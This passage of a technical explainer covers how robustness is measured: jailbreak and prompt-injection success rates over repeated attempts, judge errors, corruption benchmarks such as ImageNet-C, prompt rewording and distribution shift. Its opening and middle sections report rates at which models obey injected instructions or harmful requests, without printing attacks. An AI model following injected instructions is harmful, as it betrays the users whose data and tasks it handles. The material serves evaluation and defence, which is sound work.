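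Simply repeating a harmful request was a strong attack. When the team sent Llama 2 7B Chat a set of undisguised harmful requests 50 times each, the judge counted at least one reply as a successful attack for 83% of them. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries per goal, reported 88% for the best method on the same model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is uncertain. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak is effective should show that it succeeds more often than repeating the undisguised request the same number of times.

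### The same average with different risks

The formula applies to one goal, and goals differ in difficulty. For example, suppose 2% of single attempts succeed against each of two hypothetical agents, C and D. Against C, every attempt has a 2% chance of success, whatever the goal. Against D, attempts always succeed for 2% of the goals and never succeed for the other 98%.

| Attempts per goal | Agent C | Agent D |
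|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish C from D. Yet a persistent attacker will probably get C to do anything on the list, while D's developer has only a few goals to fix. When goals vary in difficulty, the estimand is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ over all goals. For a given average p and K > 1, the estimand is largest when all goals are equally hard. Using the single-attempt ASR as p therefore gives an upper limit for independent attempts, and the true figure can be far lower.

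Real agents fall between C and D. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan gave these results for an Anthropic model:

| Attempts | Reported ASR | ASR if every goal had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula gives the values in the last column. They are close to the reported figure at 10 attempts but far from it at 100, which suggests that attacks achieved some goals quickly and never achieved over a third of the goals, so the 63% at 100 attempts could not have been calculated from the 4.7% alone.

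The curve also depends on what the agent is doing, so a result from one setting may be a poor guide to another. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an ASR of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, though that result doesn't rule out a small failure rate. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Extra safeguards cut the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

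Each attempt uses compute, so a curve of ASR against attempts also roughly shows how ASR changes with compute. The match is only rough because two methods can use very different amounts of compute for the same number of attempts. In the Llama 2 comparison, the established method ran 500 search steps to produce one final prompt, while the other method mostly just sampled replies. Comparing methods at equal compute therefore requires recording compute as well as the number of attempts. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than it predicts.

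The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how many a real attacker would get. Instructions planted on a busy web page may reach thousands of agents, while a service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests leaves its users few tries. Attackers can also switch models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several. If four models each have a 2% chance of complying and a fifth has a 60% chance, an attacker who tries all five succeeds about 63% of the time, assuming independence, and nearly all of that risk comes from the fifth model.

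### Attacks that work only sometimes

Counting a goal as met after one success makes sense when one success is enough to cause harm, as when an agent emails out a password, but it overstates how reliable the attack is. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of K successes in a row is pᴷ.

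In 2026, researchers tested several jailbreak attacks on models of different sizes and makers and found that the attack success rate (ASR) could fall by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed more than once. Selection probably explains part of such a fall, because a search that stops at the first harmful reply often stops at a prompt that succeeded by chance, which makes the prompt look more reliable than it is.

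Because of this instability, rerunning a comparison of two models can change the result even with the same models, prompts and judge. Repeating every prompt several times and reporting the full distribution of success, goal by goal, would show whether a model resembles C or D. Readers could also calculate the rate for one success, for several in a row, or for any number of tries up to the number made.

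### Requests that aren't harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues found that some tests are flawed before anyone attacks the model. The study of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 requests that were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these requests counted as successes on the first try without any jailbreak. One adult content request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid.

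The study also reported that its highest ASR on two OpenAI models, over 80%, was for political activities, which OpenAI explicitly banned. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the policy in force at the time and found that complying would have been a clear violation for one, borderline for seven, and plainly acceptable for two. Several requests asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden, which it could confirm without doing it.

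Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related weakness. If a model's ASR is higher for hate speech than for fraud, the testers may have written easier requests about hate speech. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests are sampled from what users ask, because the rates then describe how often the model misbehaves in real use.

The definition of success is often just as vague. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

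In one example, a model asked for fake news writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. A judge that looks for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack. A person might say that the output couldn't harm anyone. Before counting successes, a tester has to decide whether an attack succeeds whenever the model obeys or only when its output could do harm.

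### Errors by the judge

Even with a clear criterion, the judge makes mistakes, and their effect on ASR follows from two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. With one attempt per goal, a proportion α of the replies are real successes and contribute TPR · α to the expected ASR. The remaining 1 − α contribute FPR · (1 − α). So

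E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. Those numbers imply the following error rates:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
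| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on System 1 and wrongly counts more failed attacks on System 2 as successes. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't make the comparison fair, even if the judge is equally accurate on both.

If people check a sample of replies from each system by hand, they can estimate the two rates and solve the formula for α:

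α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System 1 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System 2. The correction requires separate error rates for each system, which jailbreak studies rarely report.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 0.2% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the expected measured ASR is 1.2%, mostly from false alarms. If the true rate doubled to 0.4%, the measured ASR would rise only to about 1.4%. Repeated attempts make the error larger. With 100 attempts per goal and independent false alarms at a rate of 1%, a system that resists every attack would have a measured ASR of 63%.

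In practice, judges' accuracy does vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. In the same study, both kinds of judge often misclassified a particular type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

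Wan and colleagues isolated the judge's effect by having eight automated judges score the same replies. They used 520 harmful requests and an existing attack on two of Meta's models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies by hand. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
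| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier, a model built to score jailbreak tests, missed 16 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews, of the 26 that the researcher had found for Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation, a general filter for harmful text, flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the researcher had not counted as successes. Of these, 32 appeared to be refusals, mainly of requests about bombs and other weapons. The filter receives only the reply, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

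The gap under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but it seems to come largely from misclassified refusals. The models were within a point of each other under six of the eight judges, as they were under the hand labels. One person assigned those labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies (89%). But the other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labelled as successes, so the judges disagreed on most of the cases that determine the attack success rate.

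Changing the scoring rule can change the attack success rate (ASR) even when the judge's ratings stay the same. One of the eight judges rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Large differences remained whichever judge was used. The team also tried a much stronger attack, and every judge scored it above the weaker one, by 58 to 91 points. The choice of judge is therefore most likely to distort a comparison when two models are only a few points apart, as many current models are.

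### Which current figures can be compared

The most useful published comparisons of agents test all the models on one benchmark with a stated number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes such a comparison from Anthropic's system card of July 2026. It gives the chance that an indirect prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts:

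| Model | Developer | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The figures measure the same quantity for each model, so the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is informative about these attacks. However, Anthropic published this result about its own product, on a benchmark it helped design.

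Opus 5's 0.2% and Opus 4.5's 4.7% are not comparable because they come from different attacks, so the drop reflects a change of test as well as a change of model. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score.

Later in 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with independent results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's prompt injection rates within 15 attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Argon's 2.3% can't safely be ranked against the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, even though both allow 15 attempts, because the changelog of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, which may contain different attacks from the test in Anthropic's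 card. Within the tracker, a quirk of the judge is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Argon and Nemotron, but the 0.2 points between Argon and Carbon could easily be noise.

Other tests on the same site allow fewer attempts. For requests about chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance of a break in one attempt, which is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These two rates can be compared with each other, but not with a rate for 15 prompt injections, which involves a different goal and more attempts. iAfrica notes that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

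TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded, averaged over attempts, as did about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. The 20.0% for the same model in Anthropic's card doesn't contradict this, because that test allows 15 attempts and uses different attacks. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a robustness score equivalent to a 2.87% failure rate. That would be an improvement on 3.77% if OpenAI used the same attacks and scoring for both models, which a reader can't assume.

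Robustness scores make large changes in failure rates look small. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's score was 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking and 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the share of failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat also warns against comparing the 0.963 with the 31.5% attack success rate that Anthropic reported for its model in a browser. OpenAI had used known attacks on one type of task, while Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model's behaviour across 129 browser environments. Anthropic's higher number partly reflects a harder test, so a buyer who compared the two would penalise Anthropic for testing more thoroughly.

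Attack success in public contests can validly be reported per attempt or per participant, and the two rates can differ widely. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. By model, this rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) broke at least one model.

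An earlier contest with the UK's AI Security Institute shows a similar spread. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or about 3.4%. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) summarises Gray Swan's contest results both as attack success rates of 100% and as one violation in every 25 chats. Both figures can be correct because the rate per agent is 100% if every agent fails at least once, however rare failures are per chat.

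Attack success rates from contests are harder to compare across models than those from a fixed benchmark, because participants choose what to attack and when to give up. Two models may therefore face different people, goals and levels of effort. A model that attracts many beginners will have a lower success rate per attempt than an equally vulnerable one that experts concentrate on. Contests are better at finding new attacks, which testers can then run against every model under the same conditions.

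Readers usually can't make published rates comparable afterwards if they were measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the data earlier researchers had logged were not detailed enough to reanalyse. A record of every attempt, with its goal, the model's reply and the judge's verdict, would let others recalculate two models' rates for the same number of attempts and apply a better judge to the old replies.

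## Random and meaning-preserving changes

A model's input can change without anyone trying to make the model fail. For example, a shaky camera might blur a photograph, a clerk might round an income to the nearest thousand, or a customer might ask a common question in unusual words. To test robustness to such changes, the tester takes ordinary test items, applies changes that should leave the correct answers the same, and counts how often the model is still right. The tester doesn't need to search for the most harmful change.

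### Noisy and blurred images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a widely used test of this kind, called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of damage, or corruptions, to the ImageNet validation photographs:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse);
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom);
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness);
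- digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the photographs. Developers should not train a model on these corruptions before testing it, since the test is meant to measure how well the model handles damage it wasn't trained on.

The tester measures the model's error rate E for each corruption type c at each severity s. The next step is to add up the five error rates for a type and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

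CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values of CE(c) and is usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They remark that "any baseline will do", but the choice of reference model can affect the ranking. For a single corruption type, every model has the same denominator, so the order stays the same. Averaged over types, errors count for more wherever the reference model made few of them. Here is an invented case with two corruption types:

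| | Error under noise | Error under brightness | Plain average | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Model P | 60% | 28% | 44% | 72.5% |
| Model Q | 48% | 36% | 42% | 75% |

Q makes fewer errors overall, but P scores better once errors are divided by the reference model's. The reference model did well under brightness changes, so Q's errors there count twice as much as its errors under noise. If the reference model were always wrong, the score would equal the plain average error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the divided score. It also notes that researchers have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C, so mCE values from two papers may not be comparable.

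The mCE measures the level of performance on damaged images. To measure the drop, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's clean error from its error rates before dividing, which gives the relative mCE. The two measures disagree about ResNet-50:

| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
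| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors on damaged images than AlexNet, but damage adds slightly more to its error rate than to AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 does worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on damaged ones. A single corruption type can have a large effect on the mCE. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a lower clean error than AlexNet but an mCE of 104.4%, and about half of the excess over 100% comes from JPEG compression.

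Slight changes to a picture can also change a model's answer. For a companion test, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph gradually shifts, tilts or changes size. They measured the flip probability, the chance that a model's answer changes from one frame to the next, regardless of whether the answers are correct. For ResNet-18, it was 15.6% as pictures changed size.

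The mCE gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, though Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency. A developer choosing a model for an indoor camera, which never films snow, should therefore reweight the types or drop some. The list also leaves out many kinds of corruption. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes later test sets that fill some of these gaps. One uses ten corruptions chosen to look as unlike the original ones as possible, and another adds blur or fog according to the scene's three-dimensional layout. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models and training sets did not necessarily improve robustness to corruptions, and that the gains were negligible relative to the extra computation.

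### Small changes to tabular data

Banks and hospitals often use models that read rows of a table, where a column might hold a person's income or age. Adding the same amount of noise to every column would make no sense, because a change of 5 is trivial for an income and large for an age. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, therefore scale the noise to each column. The change to column j is

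Δxⱼ = εⱼ × b × σⱼ

where σⱼ is the column's standard deviation, b is a budget such as 2%, and εⱼ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, a 2% budget changes them by $400 or so.

The noise can follow the correlations between columns. If unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises, the altered rows should show the same pattern, or the model will be tested on economic conditions that hardly ever occur. At small perturbation budgets, following the correlations makes little difference. The Wells Fargo researchers also offer an adaptive version that changes values less where the data are dense and more where they are sparse.

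The tester has to round a column of whole numbers, such as a count of missed payments, after adding noise. But if the count has a standard deviation of 2, a 2% budget adds noise of about 0.04, and rounding restores the original count. The model then seems insensitive to changes in that column only because the test never made any. Prakash R and colleagues therefore increase the noise for such columns. They are more cautious about categories, since changing "winter" to "summer" without adjusting the temperature produces an implausible row.

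To score a model, they alter each row K times and compare the new predictions with the original one. The score for row i is the root mean square of the differences:

rPPVᵢ = √[ (1/K) Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² ]

Here ŷᵢ is the original prediction and ŷᵢₖ is the prediction after change k. The model's overall score, called ArPPV, is the average of the row scores. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 10% risk of default, and four small changes move the prediction to 11%, 9%, 11% and 15%. The row's score is √7, or about 2.6 percentage points. If the tester used the maximum difference instead, the score would be 5 points.

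Predictions with a low ArPPV are stable but may still be wrong. A high ArPPV isn't always a fault, because the true risk may change sharply at some threshold. Prakash R and colleagues advise using the measure mainly to compare models, since it has no upper limit and no natural passing mark.

### Probabilistic robustness

Random changes lend themselves to a simple score for each item, the share of changes that it survives. For an input x with correct answer y, its probabilistic robustness is

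PR(x) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ]

where f is the model and δ is a change drawn at random from a stated distribution. A tester estimates it by drawing, say, 100 changes and counting correct answers.

Averaging PR over all items gives an average-case score. A stricter measure, *probabilistic accuracy* or ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of items with a PR of at least 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.05, an item passes if the model is right under at least 95% of changes. As ρ falls towards zero, ProbAcc(ρ) approaches the worst-case score.

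*Probabilistically Robust Learning* reports these measures for CIFAR-10 models under changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. Three of the training methods show how the ranking depends on the measure:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) | Probabilistically robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.4% | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| Average over random changes | 91.3% | 84.2% | 93.8% |
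| ProbAcc(0.05) | 84.2% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| ProbAcc(0.01) | 79.2% | 82.3% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 1.3% | 47.1% | 0.7% |

The ordinary model does better than the adversarially trained one on average across random changes, but worse when an item counts as correct only if the model gets it right under 99% of changes. The model trained for probabilistic robustness does best on both measures, yet an attacker can make it misclassify nearly every image. Harmful changes can be so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, even though a gradient-guided search finds them easily.

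Researchers disagree about which items to include. In *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 trained models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) count only the items that a model classified correctly before any change. They object that a model can be "robustly wrong", and they treat it as an error that the earlier paper's code includes items the model had misclassified. Their choice can reverse a ranking. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, an ordinary model had a ProbAcc(0.01) of 89.8% and an adversarially trained one had 98.0%. Multiplying these by the models' clean accuracies of 94.9% and 83.8% gives about 85% and 82% of all images, so the ordinary model ranks higher when all images are counted.

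Both versions are legitimate, but the one with the larger denominator is better for choosing a model. It covers all the errors users will meet, provided that an item counts as a success only if the answer is correct. This version doesn't always favour the ordinary model. When the noise was four times as large, the average PR over all images was about 80% for the adversarially trained model and about 45% for the ordinary one.

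Realistic damage to images can lower PR a lot. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested two networks on slides of bowel tissue. ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.7%, but its PR was 66.0% under defocus blur and 40.2% under motion blur. The more accurate ResNet-50 had a PR about 6 points higher under defocus blur and almost the same under motion blur.

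A strict threshold needs many random changes per item. An item that fails on 2% of changes shouldn't pass at ρ = 0.01, but in a test with 100 changes, it has a 40% chance of failing at most once and passing. This affects every model in a comparison, but it most helps models with many items that narrowly miss the threshold.

### Building a set of equivalent prompts

Small numerical noise has no obvious counterpart in a written question. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) distinguish two kinds of non-adversarial change. One is variation in the prompt, such as a paraphrase, a synonym or reordered multiple-choice options. The other is noise, such as typing or speech-to-text errors.

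A tester can vary the question or the template around it, which holds the instructions and the answer format. Templates take less work to check, because the same set can be used for every question in a benchmark. Rewording each of 1,000 questions twenty times produces 20,000 texts to check. Another language model usually writes them, and some will differ in meaning from the original. For example, replacing "at least three" with "more than three" can change the correct answer. A person can compare each version with the original, or answer it without seeing the original and then check that the answer matches the original's.

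Even a few faulty rewordings can distort a strict score. If each item has 20 rewordings, and each rewording has a 2% chance of changing the correct answer, about a third of items will have at least one faulty rewording. A perfect model marked against the original answers would appear to fail all those items.

Testers also need to separate the effect of wording from randomness in the model's replies. They can turn off the randomness, or send the original prompt 20 times and see how much the answers vary.

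Several summaries of the results are in use:

- mean accuracy over all versions;
- the standard deviation of accuracy between templates, or the gap between the best and worst template;
- accuracy with the worst template;
- the share of items answered correctly in every version;
- consistency, the share of items that get the same answer in every version, right or wrong.

Accuracy can be the same for every template while many individual answers change. If each of ten templates causes errors on a different 5% of items, every template scores 95%, so the standard deviation is zero and there is no gap between the best and worst templates. Yet the model answers only half of the items correctly with all ten templates. RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark described in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), avoids this problem by looking for the worst prompt for each item. Even strong models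 did much worse on those prompts, which were hard to predict.

### Prompt sensitivity and faulty scoring

Early results suggested that the wording and format of a prompt could greatly affect a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which scores differed by up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and 54.9% with its best. A third study, with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances, found that paraphrasing prompts changed the ranking of models.

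Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that scoring methods contribute to the changes in score between prompt templates. In many multiple-choice tests, the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer, whatever the model would write in reply. Other tests mark an answer wrong unless it is in a fixed format. A new template can therefore lower the score by changing how the model expresses its answer, even if the answer is right.

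To test this, the team ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates that GPT-4o paraphrased from the original prompts. They switched off randomness in the replies. They scored the replies in the usual way and again with a judge, a language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under the usual scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers. The ranking of the models also varied less between templates with the judge. The next table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models, where 1 means two templates rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

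| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 whether it or a language model scored the answers. The accuracy of the scoring therefore seems to matter more than whether a language model does it.

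Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence supports this more strongly for overall accuracy than for individual answers. When people marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, only 73% of questions got the same verdict every time. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 52%. Even on ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions were right under some templates and wrong under others, though Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

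A language model used as a judge is also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions in five ways and ranked four models on 100 samples per task, averaged over three rounds. When the judge graded answers for correctness on SQuAD v2, a reading test, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. Qwen3.6-Plus came first under one wording and last under another. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the order of the scoring rules could also shift a judge's scores.

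These findings are consistent with those of Hua and colleagues, who got similar results when they replaced the judge model but did not vary the wording of its prompt. A tester can check for this problem with little extra work by rescoring the same replies with several versions of the judge's prompt.

Rankings of closely matched models remain fragile. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single type of change, such as typing errors or extra spaces, altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, even a swap between two nearly tied models, so it shows that a ranking from one prompt is unreliable, but not that the differences in accuracy were large.

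Choosing one "best" prompt for each model is also a problem, because the winning prompt may depend on the random seed or on which test items the tester happened to use (*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, 2026).

### Models A and B under 20 rewordings

In the invented comparison, the developer now writes 20 rewordings of each of the 1,000 items and checks that they keep the meaning.

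| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 91% |
| Mean accuracy over rewordings | 90% | 89% |
| Items right on all 20 rewordings | 68% | 80% |

A has the higher mean, but B is right every time on 120 more items because its errors are concentrated on fewer items. A gives 18,000 correct answers out of 20,000. The 680 items it always gets right account for 13,600 of those, so A gets 4,400 of the 6,400 answers on its other 320 items right, or 69%. B gets only 45% right on its other 200 items.

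The 1-point difference in the mean is weak evidence that A is better. The 20 rewordings of an item are not independent, so the margin of error on each mean depends mainly on the 1,000 original items. It is at least ±0.9 points for A and ±1.4 for B. The 12-point difference in the share of items each model gets right on all 20 rewordings is much larger than the margin of about ±3 points on each share.

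That share also depends on the number of rewordings. A model that answers an item correctly for 95% of possible wordings has a 77% chance of getting all the rewordings right if there are five, and a 36% chance if there are 20. The developer must therefore use the same number of rewordings for both models and report it. If each user asks a question once and all errors are equally serious, the developer should compare the models' means, which are almost equal. B would be the better choice for answering questions about welfare benefits, where two people in the same position should get the same correct answer however they phrase the question.

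## Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a model is applied to items from a different population than its training data, such as patients at another hospital or photographs from another country. Unlike adding noise or rewording, it leaves the individual items unchanged.

### Which part of the distribution changes

A data distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting input x together with correct answer y. It factors in two ways:

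P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x | y) is how often each input occurs among those with a given answer.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. If a hospital opens a ward for the elderly, its X-ray model receives more X-rays of elderly patients, but any given X-ray is as likely as before to show COVID-19. The model may still do worse on these X-rays because it was trained on few of them.

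In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, during an outbreak more patients have the disease, but their X-rays look like those of earlier patients who had it. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. Its accuracy is 93.5% when 10% of patients are ill and 90.5% when 30% are. The developer can calculate the new accuracy without a new test because accuracy within each class hasn't changed.

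In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a new correct answer. If a website bans adverts for vapes, a post that used to be acceptable now breaks the rules. More training data from before the ban would not help.

The names for types of shift vary between papers. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), for example, uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in P(y) and "mechanism shift" for a change in P(x | y). Real shifts tend to mix the types. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested models on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in new places. The angles, lighting and backgrounds differed from those in training, and the mix of species probably did too.

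A model that looks excellent can fail badly when P(y | x) changes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which each item has a shape, which determines the label, and a colour, which is only correlated with it. The colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the shifted test. An ordinary model learned to rely on colour, and its accuracy fell from close to 99% in training to 14% in the shifted test. A predictor that used only the shape scored about 85% on both. Features like the colour, which predict the label in the training data but have no real bearing on it, are called spurious features.

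### Change over time and through use

The population a model is applied to can change over time, even if the model stays in one place. Miller and colleagues also used a satellite image dataset with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. Everyday objects change in appearance too, so a classifier that learned to recognize mobile phones from photographs taken in the late 2000s was not trained on any current phones.

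Some shifts come from the model itself. When a spam filter works, spammers reword their messages to get past it, which changes the mail the filter receives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a longer feedback loop for language models. The model's outputs lead users to adapt their prompts, automated evaluators shape later training data, and further training changes the model the developer deploys next. Assessing robustness is then more like monitoring a changing system than certifying a fixed classifier.

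A comparison of two models on shifted data should therefore include the date of each score. A company that runs a different model in each of two markets also can't compare them on their own traffic, because each model has helped shape the requests it gets. The company can avoid this problem by running both models on the same sample of requests.

### A second test set for ImageNet

A distribution shift can occur even when researchers carefully try to avoid one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set that matched the original. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, with upload dates from about the same period. At least ten paid workers looked at each candidate and selected the pictures that showed the target class. The final set had 10,000 images. The team did the same for CIFAR-10, with 2,000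 images.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts, where S and S′ are the old and new test sets and D and D′ are the populations behind them:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

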